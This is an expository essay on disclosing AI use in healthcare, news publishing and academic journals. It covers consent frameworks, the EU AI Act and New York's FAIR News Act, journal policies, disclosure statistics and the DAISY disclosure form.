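In a 2025 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed a way for hospitals to decide whether each AI tool calls for the patient's consent, a notice or neither. Hospitals should consider the risk of physical harm and what patients could do if told, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. The proposal covers only tools with human oversight, because autonomous AI is still rare in healthcare, as Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform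 Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) explains. An earlier framework by Rose and Shapiro, which Kusterbeck describes, had the same three outcomes but also factored in how much work the consent process would create.

An AI note-taker that listens to a consultation carries a fairly low risk of physical harm if the doctor corrects the note, though a wrong dose or a missing allergy could still hurt someone. A patient who knows about the tool can hold back something private, check the note afterwards or ask the doctor to switch the tool off. The two factors therefore support at least a notice before the conversation starts. The recording is a separate reason to ask for consent, and California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to being recorded.

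The risk of an AI-drafted reply depends on its subject. A wrong answer about chest pain could be fatal, unlike one about parking. A patient who knows that AI drafted the reply can supply missing details or ask for a call. The framework therefore gives a good reason to include a notice with clinical advice even after human review, when California does not require one. For routine messages, neither notice nor consent seems necessary.

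The sepsis alert is the hardest case because the two factors conflict. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a teaching case in which a hospital's AI tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. A missed case could kill the patient, and a false alarm could lead to needless treatment. But a feverish patient can do almost nothing with the news that software prompted the nurse to come, so a notice at the bedside has little value. Asking for consent at that point could also delay care. The hospital could instead describe the tool on its website for anyone who wants to know.

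The table compares these results with what state law probably requires. The Texas answers are interpretations, since neither Texas law names these tools.

| Tool | The two factors suggest | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taker | Notice, plus consent to the recording | Consent to the recording, but no AI notice under AB 3030 for the note itself | Probably a notice under HB 149 |
| Drafted reply with clinical advice | Notice | No notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it | Probably a notice, especially if the draft recommends treatment |
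| Sepsis alert | Neither at the bedside | No notice, because the alert goes to the nurse | Probably a notice, which can come later in an emergency |

Texas may therefore require disclosure of the tool that patients can do least about. This is reasonable if patients are entitled to know how a hospital reached a decision, but it works poorly if disclosure is meant to help them act.

*Consent All the Way Down*, a critique published by Stanford Law School, argues that the framework relies on human oversight to catch errors even though it lists reasons why such oversight often fails. This is a serious problem for the drafted reply, which seems low-risk only if the nurse's review works. The critique also objects that the framework treats patients' ability to respond as something they either have or lack, when it is a matter of degree. A patient told about an AI draft could phone the clinic, but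 only if she has time and expects someone to answer. Finally, the critique raises concerns about making patients responsible for quality control.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a qualitative study, proposes a middle step called assent, which requires more than a notice but less than formal consent. The study also questions the comparison between AI and a colleague's advice. Doctors choose to call a colleague, but hospitals almost always send them AI alerts they didn't ask for, and the alerts typically prompt an action. Many AI tools also can't explain their advice as a colleague can. A sepsis alert is therefore quite unlike Cohen's imagined case of a young doctor calling a mentor, though typing a question into a chatbot is closer to it.

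### What patients say they want

Surveys find that most people want to be told when AI is used in their care. Mello and colleagues cite recent polling in which 63% of respondents said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. In the same group of surveys, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and only a third trusted healthcare systems to use it responsibly.

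These figures probably reflect people's attitudes better than they predict which notices people would read. Saying yes to a notice in a survey takes no effort, and a general question about "AI in your care" does not distinguish AI used for billing from AI used to diagnose cancer.

Smaller studies show that people distinguish between administrative and clinical uses of AI. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study, 28 of 42 participants (66.7%) rated it important or very important to hear about every use of AI in their care, and 30 (71.4%) said the same about learning how AI is used. In the focus groups, though, some participants were content not to hear about AI in scheduling or notifications but wanted to know about its role in surgery, diagnosis or monitoring. One said they would then know whom to contact if something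 went wrong. The sample is too small to estimate what patients in general want, but it suggests that people who ask to hear about "every use" may not mean it literally.

Some patients do not want to know. In the study *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one man said of his doctor's AI, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," and compared it to a plumber's tools. Another patient wanted to hear that the opinion was the doctor's own but that AI had influenced it. Patients who trusted their doctor tended to need less detail, while those who wanted more control preferred to know more. The physicians were also divided.

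Doctors are reluctant to disclose AI use partly because of the workload. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus group study, patient advocates and ethicists often agreed that providers should tell patients about AI use at the point of care, including when AI helps write portal messages. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for each type of suture. The polling suggests that many people have views about AI, so the comparison is better suited to tools that patients have no particular views about.

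*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* concludes that patients' stated wish to know outweighs hypothetical worries about disclosure. That seems right for diagnosis and treatment, where the small studies and the polling agree. It is less convincing for background software, which some of the same patients say they don't need to be told about.

### When a patient asks

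In states without special statutes, doctors may still have to disclose their use of AI if a patient asks directly. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, described this as one exception in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), though she shares Cohen's view that consent law mostly does not make doctors volunteer the information. She favours "proportionate transparency" as the fairest approach.

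Professional bodies' general rules on honesty already apply when a doctor is asked about AI use. The American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics require physicians to be honest in all professional interactions, so a doctor who is asked cannot deny having used it. The association's AI principles also call for disclosure when AI directly affects patient care or medical decisions, whether or not anyone asks. In Britain, the General Medical Council's guidance on consent requires doctors to answer patients' questions honestly and as fully as is practical.

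Doctors have to know what their software does to answer patients' questions about it well. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* suggests that physicians review their AI systems and disclosure procedures, including how vendors use each tool and the data it collects. The article *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that clinicians explain what the model does, whether patient data leaves the institution, how much a human reviews and what remains uncertain.

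If the woman with the dizzy spells asks her nurse, "Did you write this?", AB 3030 doesn't specify what the nurse should say, because the exemption removed the disclaimer. An honest answer is that software drafted the message and the nurse read it before sending. If she then asks whether the nurse looked at her chart, the nurse may have to say no, but can open it while the patient is still on the phone.

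## Journalism: readers who cannot easily ask

A duty to disclose AI use on request would do little for most people who rely on the news, because they usually have nobody to ask. A patient can phone her nurse to ask who wrote a message, but news outlets have thousands or millions of readers and know few of them by name. Most readers have no contract with the outlet, and subscribers agree to standard terms, so they cannot add a clause about AI as a company can with its law firm. A reader will act on a storm warning long before an editor answers an email about it, and the answer would reach only that reader.

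Three newsroom practices come closest to a duty to disclose AI use on request. One is publishing an AI policy, from which readers can get some answers without asking. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The Guardian had all released guidelines by the summer of 2023, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Readers can learn from a policy what an outlet allows, but not whether or how it used AI in a particular article.

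Some outlets also have an ombudsman, who investigates readers' complaints. They can question the reporter and publish the answer, so one person's question informs other readers. But the answer comes after the article is published, and only if someone suspected something.

The third practice is a short label that readers can click to see what the AI did and who checked it. Clicking is much like asking, except that the answer is immediate. But readers can click a label only if the outlet already shows one, so this practice also depends on disclosure by default.

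### What the EU requires of publishers

The European Union's AI Act has required publishers to label some AI-generated text since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(4), deployers (people or organisations that use an AI system professionally) must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Article 50(4) also requires labels on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that could pass as authentic.

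The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "public interest" broadly to include politics, public health, consumer safety and any scientific or cultural development that people might debate. An AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision counts, as does a lifestyle article on diets for a particular disease, but a fantasy novel does not. A consultant's advice to a client is also excluded, because the duty covers only published text. The memo about ending a lease would therefore need no label under Article 50(4).

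Readers must be able to see the label when they first encounter the text. A notice in the terms of use is not enough, so a newsroom's AI policy can't replace a label. A label that opens to show more should be acceptable if the part readers see first discloses the AI use.

A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, did not delay this duty for publishers. It gave extra time, until 2 December 2026, only to providers of generative AI systems that were already on the market, and only for adding machine-readable marks to their output. Publishers need not label texts published before August, but they must label a text that AI generated in July if they publish it in September. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

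The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission (2026) approved their content in July but said they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language.

Publishers can also sign a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up and the European Commission published in June. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes the code's guidance on designing and placing labels, and an optional EU icon. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, cautions that signing does not guarantee compliance, which the authorities still have to assess.

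### The exemption for edited text

A published text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exemption covers only text, so a newspaper must label a deepfake even if an editor has approved it.

California exempts patient messages that a provider has "read and reviewed", without defining those words. The European Commission says reviewers must deliberately examine the substance of a text, have relevant knowledge and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, a review by another AI system or a cursory approval isn't enough.

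The exemption also ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text. If a newspaper's website adds an AI-generated summary to a reporter's article after an editor has checked it, the summary needs a label unless someone checks it too. This could affect many newsrooms, since automatic summaries save time mainly because nobody has to write or check them.

The second condition is that a person or organisation has ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. According to the guidelines, the outlet should publish their identity and contact details somewhere easy to find, though a website's terms and conditions will do. An exempt article needs no AI label, so readers who want to know whether AI was involved can use those details to ask, but Article 50(4) does not oblige anyone to answer.

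Established news organisations will probably find the exemption easy to use. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures. Most labels on text are therefore likely to appear on articles that nobody has properly checked, much like the disclaimers on California's patient messages. Readers can't conclude that a person wrote an article just because it has no label.

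This result is reasonable for readers who care mainly about accuracy, but it doesn't help those who object to AI itself, such as the illustrator who would never knowingly pay for AI-drafted advice. The exemption is also as hard to enforce as California's. Anyone affected can complain to a regulator, but few readers would know a label was missing.

### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature passed a different kind of labelling rule in June 2026. The bill had bipartisan support in both chambers, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it and appears not to have decided by early December. If she signs it, it will take effect 60 days later.

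The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), applies to news media content accessible in the state that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by generative AI. Such content would need a conspicuous notice at the top of the page or, for audio, a spoken one at the start. "News media" includes sports, weather and entertainment as well as news. The state attorney general could issue subpoenas and ask a court to stop violations. The court could also impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

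The Ethics and Journalism Initiative reports that earlier versions would also have required human oversight of AI systems, protected journalists' confidential sources and made employers tell staff about new AI tools. Legislators removed these provisions and kept only the labeling requirement.

They also exempted content that is eligible for copyright registration from the labeling requirement. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, explains that works wholly generated by AI do not currently qualify for copyright in the United States because they have no human author. But a larger work can qualify even if it includes some AI-generated material. The exemption could therefore cover many stories that journalists write with AI's help.

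The EU's exemption depends on whether someone checked the text, while New York's depends on whether a person contributed enough to count as an author. The difference matters in ordinary cases, such as when a model drafts a report on a council meeting from the official minutes. The results below for that case are interpretations of the two texts.

| What people do with the draft | EU AI Act | New York bill |
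|---|---|---|
| Publish it unread | Label | Label |
| Check every fact but change nothing | No label, if someone holds editorial responsibility | Probably a label, because checking facts does not make someone an author |
| Rewrite much of it but check no facts | Label | Probably no label, because the rewritten report may qualify for copyright |

The EU's approach is better for readers who want to know whether they can rely on the report, but the EU reader in the second row never learns that a model wrote every sentence. New York's is better for readers who want to know whether a person wrote the report, but the New York reader in the last row sees no warning that the figures might be wrong.

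### The unions' case and the press-freedom objections

Unions representing journalists, writers, actors and directors support the bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild-CWA, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. Schleuss also argued that language models work with probability and don't understand the difference between fact and fiction. The Writers Guild of America East's *New York Legislature Passes Landmark Bill to Disclose AI-Generated News* (2026) presents the bill as a way to restore public trust in professional journalism.

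The bill is also meant to protect jobs. Its statement of intent refers to a strong government interest in preserving "human news work". With the workplace rules gone, the bill could protect jobs only indirectly, if publishers were reluctant to print articles with an AI label.

Schleuss is right that a voluntary policy gives readers little protection if an outlet ignores it, but the bill would not make outlets follow their own policies either. An outlet that promised to have an editor check every AI-assisted story could break that promise without violating the bill, as long as it applied the required labels.

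Press-freedom groups object mainly on constitutional grounds. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told the Initiative that the bill would force news organisations to adopt the government's preferred message. He argues that even a label that looks neutral makes journalists take a position in a public controversy, because it singles out one technology. New York already requires labels on AI-generated performers in advertisements, but American law gives advertising less protection than editorial content. Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny to the bill, a test that few laws survive.

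Publishers and broadcasters are more worried about investigations. To decide whether AI "substantially" created a story, the attorney general might have to examine how a newsroom gathered and wrote it. Newsrooms often investigate state officials, so the attorney general could abuse this power. Calvert notes that the copyright exemption would not prevent such investigations. This objection is more convincing than the one about the label's wording, because the harm doesn't depend on whether readers think a label is political.

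Critics also say that "substantially" is too vague. A journalism professor at New York University asked the Initiative whether the word would cover polishing grammar or using a model for research. The copyright exemption would probably settle the grammar case, since a reporter who corrects spelling with AI is still the author. It would help less with an article that a reporter assembled from several AI drafts, because it is hard to decide how much human work copyright law requires. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the cost of working this out could fall hardest on the smallest outlets.

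Calvert doubts that AI labels would restore trust, citing a Pew Research Center finding that 57% of Americans have low confidence in journalists to act in the public's best interests. Much of that distrust is older than generative AI. But a label could still be useful if it helped readers decide which articles to check, even if it didn't make them trust journalists more.

Hochul's veto of another AI bill on 20 November suggests that she may take the constitutional objections seriously. That bill would have required generative AI systems to warn users about possible errors. She called it "inflexible" and objected that it would cover artistic and expressive content (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it regulates what news organisations publish, which American courts protect strongly.

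### Where newsrooms and press councils draw the line

Newsrooms' own rules differ on which uses readers should hear about.

In Britain, The Guardian said in its 2023 policy that it would include "significant elements" generated by AI only if there was a specific benefit, human oversight and permission from a senior editor, and that it would be open with readers when it did. The policy leaves editors to judge what is significant.

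The same year, Canada's CBC promised its audiences "no surprises". It said it would tell them about any AI-generated content before they read, heard or watched it. This rule is easier to apply than The Guardian's test, because staff don't have to decide whether an AI-written paragraph is important enough to mention. They still have to decide when a sentence reworded by AI counts as AI-generated.

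The Associated Press, an American news agency, initially tried to avoid the need to label AI-written text by not publishing any. Under its 2023 standards, staff had to treat AI output as unvetted source material and could not use it to create publishable content. Such a ban becomes harder to keep as AI becomes part of ordinary writing software.

The German Press Council, which handles complaints against newspapers and magazines, holds publishers responsible under its press code for all their editorial content, including content generated by AI. The rule doesn't have to distinguish trivial from material uses of AI, because a false statement breaks the code whether a person or a model wrote it. But the rule doesn't help a reader who wants to know which one did.

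Garina reports that, under the EU's draft guidelines, spell-checking, grammar correction and format conversion generally fell outside Article 50. All these approaches treat correcting a reporter's grammar as minor and writing an article as major. They are less clear about uses in between, such as suggesting an angle, choosing quotations or condensing a long interview. These uses can have more effect on what readers learn than a machine-written paragraph about the weather.

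Newsrooms often update their policies, so any of these rules may change. Readers who wanted to rely on one would have to check the current version, and few are likely to do that before reading the news.

### A reading list of invented books

In May 2025, several organisations missed undisclosed AI use in a summer supplement distributed by the Chicago Sun-Times. Ten of the 15 books on its recommended reading list did not exist. The list attributed invented titles to real authors, including Isabel Allende. Readers noticed and posted pictures of the page online.

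A freelancer, not the newspaper's staff, had written the list for King Features, a company that supplies content to newspapers, and admitted using AI without checking the results. The Philadelphia Inquirer had also carried the supplement. The Sun-Times removed it from its digital edition, told subscribers it would not charge them for that issue, and promised to label outside content clearly as such and hold it to its newsroom's standards. King Features stopped working with the freelancer.

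The Sun-Times could not have told readers about AI use it did not know about. A newspaper's duty to disclose therefore needs to be backed by contracts that require freelancers and suppliers to disclose their AI use to whoever buys their work. An editor who knew that a model had compiled the list would also have had good reason to spend a few minutes looking up the titles.

The new laws might not have helped much. Under the EU guidelines, an organisation that only distributes content made by others is not a deployer, so a newspaper in the same position might owe no label. A summer reading list also might not count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. New York's bill does cover entertainment, but it requires "news media content" to carry a label without specifying who must add it, so the newspaper, the supplier and the freelancer could blame each other.

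### What readers want labelled, and what they notice

According to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, more than 60% of respondents in a 2025 report by Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn trust, said news organisations should use AI only if they establish clear ethical guidelines. This shows support for having a policy, but not necessarily for labelling every use.

People agree much less about which uses need a label. In 2024, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Only 5% thought none of the listed uses needed disclosure. But just 32% wanted a label when AI edits spelling and grammar, and 35% when it writes a headline. The figure was 47% for both writing the text of an article and analysing data.

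These answers support a line between minor and major uses, but just under half of respondents wanted a label even on AI-written articles. The result for data analysis fits the current rules particularly poorly. A reporter might use AI to find a pattern in thousands of hospital records and then write the story without it. The EU's duty covers text that AI generated or manipulated, and New York's covers content that AI substantially created, so neither would clearly require a label, even though the whole story depends on the AI's analysis.

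When the Reuters Institute surveyed the same six countries in 2025, 77% of people said they used news every day, but only 19% said they saw AI labels on it daily. The survey doesn't show whether outlets rarely use labels or readers overlook them. The EU's exemption for edited text gives established newspapers little reason to add more.

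## Academic publishing: a question put to every author

Readers of a research paper, like newspaper readers, will rarely ask the authors how they wrote it. But every paper goes through an editor before publication, so a journal can ask every author about AI use and print the answers. Readers then get this information without asking, as they would if authors had a duty to disclose AI use by default. The authors are still responding to a request, though, so anyone who used AI and answers "no" has lied.

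Under the ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of medical journals' common rules, journals should require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did must explain how, both in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

### A question or an instruction

Since 2023, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors to answer questions about AI when they submit a paper. Other journals instruct authors to add a statement if they used AI. The two approaches differ most when a paper says nothing about AI. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) lists four possible reasons for this silence: the authors used no AI, used it in ways they considered minor, hid a substantial use, or never thought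 about it. A mandatory question makes authors think about their AI use at least briefly, and they can no longer hide it just by saying nothing.

Weaver and colleagues are drafting a global standard for research articles and consulted on it from July to October 2026. They asked whether every paper should carry a statement on AI use, even if it only says that the authors used no AI that met the threshold for disclosure. Many journals already handle conflicts of interest this way. The drawbacks are extra work for authors and journals, the stigma of singling out one technology, and the risk that the practice will outlast the problem.

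A yes/no question about AI use needs follow-up questions about what the AI did, because a "yes" could come from an author who used it to correct some commas or from one who had a model run the statistics.

### What the main rules require

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals and publishers. Its *Authorship and AI tools* requires authors who use AI to help with writing, images, or collecting and analysing data to disclose in the methods or a similar section which tool they used and how. Neither COPE nor the ICMJE makes an explicit exception for copy-editing.

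Publishers set their own rules within this framework. In August 2026, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, introduced a traffic-light system in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026). Its *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* explains how to declare AI use. Elsevier updated its rules the same month, as Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026) explains. The *Science* journals banned nearly all AI-written text until November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Their current rules, summarised in Manusights' *Science Advances AI policy*, treat each use of AI separately. Manusights' *JAMA AI policy* summarises the JAMA Network's rules.

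| Publisher | What authors must disclose | Where | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Generative AI use, including copy-editing | A declaration at the end of the paper, with research uses described in the methods | No clear exemption |
| Elsevier | AI help in preparing the paper, and any use in the research | A separate declaration, with research uses described in the methods | Basic checks of spelling, grammar and punctuation |
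| *Science* journals | Drafting, translation, data analysis, and code changes that affect what the code does | Cover letter, plus acknowledgements or methods | Language refinement, literature searches and help gathering references |
| JAMA Network | Content creation, revision and formatting | Answers at submission and a statement in the paper | Basic tools for checking grammar, spelling and references |

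Suppose a researcher in Japan writes a paper in English and asks a chatbot to make each paragraph read more naturally. She should declare this to a Springer Nature journal. She probably has nothing to declare to *Science*, unless she wrote the paper in Japanese and had the chatbot translate it. At Elsevier, disclosure depends on whether the chatbot substantially changed her sentences. The JAMA Network would probably count the chatbot's edits as revision. If one journal rejects her paper and she sends it to another, she may have to add or remove a disclosure even though the work hasn't changed.

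Springer Nature has also reversed its position. Its earlier guidance, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, told authors that they need not declare AI-assisted copy-editing. The new rule isn't entirely clear either, because the traffic-light document lists polishing language as a "green" use with only a note that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency". An author could easily read that as making disclosure optional. Extensive copy-editing is "amber" and requires disclosure. Using a model for core research reasoning without disclosing it is "red" and not permitted.

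Some publishers ask for less. IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, encourages authors to be transparent about their use of generative AI, according to Physics World, a magazine it owns.

### Conferences and peer reviewers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many of them, allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose it fully in the paper, preferably in the acknowledgements. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) found that such policies generally leave out language-only edits and give authors little help with wording. The paper, written for an ACM conference, ends with a disclosure that covers language, tables, analysis and code. Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science required authors to list an AI system as first author. COPE and the ICMJE forbid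 this in journals because software cannot take responsibility for a paper.

Peer reviewers, who assess papers before publication, must consider confidentiality as well as authorship. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot has shared someone else's work without permission. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Reviewers*, reviewers must follow the journal's AI policy or ask permission before using AI, and should disclose any use to the journal. Springer Nature allows reviewers to use secure or institutionally approved tools, but expects them to disclose that use and forbids them from delegating their judgment to AI.

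These disclosures go to the journal, and neither rule entitles the paper's authors to hear about them. An author whose paper was rejected may therefore never learn that the review was mostly machine-written, even though it may have affected her career.

### How many authors disclose

The lowest figure comes from He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals and found that 3,556, or about 70%, required disclosure. Only 27 banned AI, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. They also estimated the amount of AI-generated text in 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025, and found that it grew at much the same rate in journals with and without a policy.

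He and Bu could search the full text of a smaller set of papers. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimated that in that quarter, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

A disclosure rule is not meant to stop people using AI, so the finding about growth is less damning than it sounds. The 0.1% figure is more worrying, but it may be too low. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask authors to disclose AI use in a separate section before the references. They also could not see what authors told editors in a form or cover letter. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with AI policies, and roughly two-thirds of journals have such a policy. If papers were spread evenly across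 the journals, the policies made little difference to disclosure.

Studies of submissions avoid some of these problems because they count what authors told the journal. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, examined 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use in 2,257 of them (2.7%), and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a published reply by the researchers, reports that the rate later reached 6%. Reviewers also had to answer questions about AI, and at most 0.9% at any journal declared using it. Perlis and colleagues think the rate may be so low because guidance forbade such use.

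The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, has required authors to disclose and describe AI use since April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that 1,431 of 25,114 submissions to its journals (5.7%) disclosed AI use between April and November that year. In 87% of those, authors had used AI to improve their writing. Only 3.1% mentioned research tasks such as collecting or analysing data.

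Surveys suggest that far more researchers use AI than disclose it, with estimates of use ranging from 28% to 76%, according to a summary of *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026). The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because researchers who use AI do not necessarily use it on every paper. But *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, Seghers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of researchers in a 2026 survey admitted they had never disclosed AI use when publishing.

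The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) compared disclosures with signs of AI use in its own submissions. A Pangram Labs detector flagged 23% of abstracts and 5% of peer-review reports submitted in 2024, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the AACR required it. In the first half of 2025, the tool flagged 36% of abstracts, while 9% of submissions disclosed AI use, so at least three-quarters of the flagged papers had no disclosure.

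These figures are harder to explain away than most because the AACR's rule is broad. According to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*, authors must declare any editing services or technologies in the acknowledgements, so an author who used AI only to polish an abstract should still have disclosed it.

### How researchers estimate AI text, and what the errors do

He and Bu's main method estimates AI use across a large group of papers. Language models use some words more often than human authors do. Researchers measure how often words appear in text known to be human and in text known to be AI-generated, then use maximum likelihood estimation to find the mixture of the two that best fits the papers they are studying. The method can show that AI text has become more common in a field, but not that a particular author used AI.

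*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used Originality.AI, a commercial detector that scores each document, to check 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 articles (2.7%) as more likely than not to contain over 10% AI-generated text, and the monthly rate reached 11.3% by the end of the period. Only 15 articles acknowledged AI help with writing. The detector flagged six of them, so 3.1% of the flagged articles had a disclosure.

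Detector errors distort the compliance figures in opposite directions. False positives make compliance look lower by counting honest authors as having hidden AI use, while misses make it look higher by leaving out authors who used AI without disclosing it.

Wolfrath and colleagues' data give a rough idea of both. Before ChatGPT and similar tools became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles a month, and most of these were probably false positives. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles throughout, about 70 of the 195 would be mistakes, and the disclosure rate among the rest would be about 5%. If it wrongly flagged 2.2%, the highest monthly figure, fewer than 40 would be genuine, and the disclosure rate would be about 17%. That is far higher than 3.1%, though most users would still not have disclosed their use.

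False positives matter less once AI use is common, and misses then matter more. If *p* is the true share of articles with AI text, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags, then:

flagged share = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

The detector caught six of the 15 articles known to have used AI, or 40%. Putting *s* = 40% and *f* = 2.2% into the equation for the last month, when the flagged share was 11.3%, gives a true share of about 24%. This is only an illustration because 15 articles are a tiny sample and some may have contained too little AI text for the detector to flag. But it shows that a detector could miss more than half of the AI use in a journal.

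Neither method can distinguish text that a model wrote from text that it only polished. If a detector flags polished text, the author may have had nothing to disclose under a rule like that of the *Science* journals. Detectors may also perform differently on text by people writing in a second language, who have more reason to use AI for polishing. The figures are therefore good evidence that readers rarely hear about AI use, but weaker evidence that authors are breaking the rules.

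### Why authors stay silent

Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, including reviewers and editors, before building a disclosure form called DAISY. Eight had never written an AI disclosure, although all had used AI in their research.

Many did not know which uses of AI counted. One professor had AI improve her language and said "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the session she remembered also using it to come up with titles. Authors may also forget how they used AI. In an experiment that Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe, people who had worked with AI on creative tasks often couldn't correctly recall a week later which ideas and sentences were their own. An author who submits a paper after a year of work is unlikely to remember better.

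Others feared that reviewers would mark them down. Some participants planned to keep their statements vague or to disclose only substantial uses. Experiments have found that disclosure can lower trust in a writer, so the fear is reasonable. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a preprint, points out that authors who disclose honestly take a risk they could avoid by staying silent. It finds that no organisation offers an appeal process specifically for people who think a disclosure counted against them.

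Participants also knew that nobody could check. "There is no proof in any sense," said one, a lecturer who also reviews papers. A journal policy reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* lets the journal ask authors for their prompts and the AI's output. In August 2025, COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction, according to Nair, writing for the publishing services company Enago. But an editor needs some reason for suspicion before using either power.

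He and Bu describe authors' reluctance as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, calls it "a lie" in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair for an author who ticks "no" after having a model draft the discussion section, but much harsher on the professor, who had never thought of grammar help as something to declare.

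### What the DAISY form changed

Authors using DAISY report how much AI helped with each of six activities: ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They also answer questions about tools, data, safeguards and human review. DAISY then turns their answers into a statement they can edit. Answering the questions takes about five to ten minutes.

Ahmetoglu and colleagues tested a disclosure form with 31 academics, who each chose a paper they had helped to write. The academics first read a short definition of what a disclosure should contain and wrote one unaided, then used the form. The researchers scored each statement on whether it included six elements that publishers ask for.

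| | Written unaided | Generated by DAISY |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of elements, out of six | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Named the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Gave the purpose | 77% | 84% |
| Located the AI use in the paper | 16% | 81% |
| Described the extent of AI use | 13% | 74% |
| Accepted responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% |

The definition told participants to include the location and accept responsibility, but few did either until the form prompted them. This is some of the best evidence that a specific question works better than an instruction. One participant's unaided statement mentioned only "grammar edits" and said the authors had written all the content. After using the form, the same person disclosed that AI had also drafted or rewritten some text and produced or revised several figures or tables. Another participant had thought no disclosure was necessary, but decided that translation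 software and advanced grammar checkers should be disclosed.

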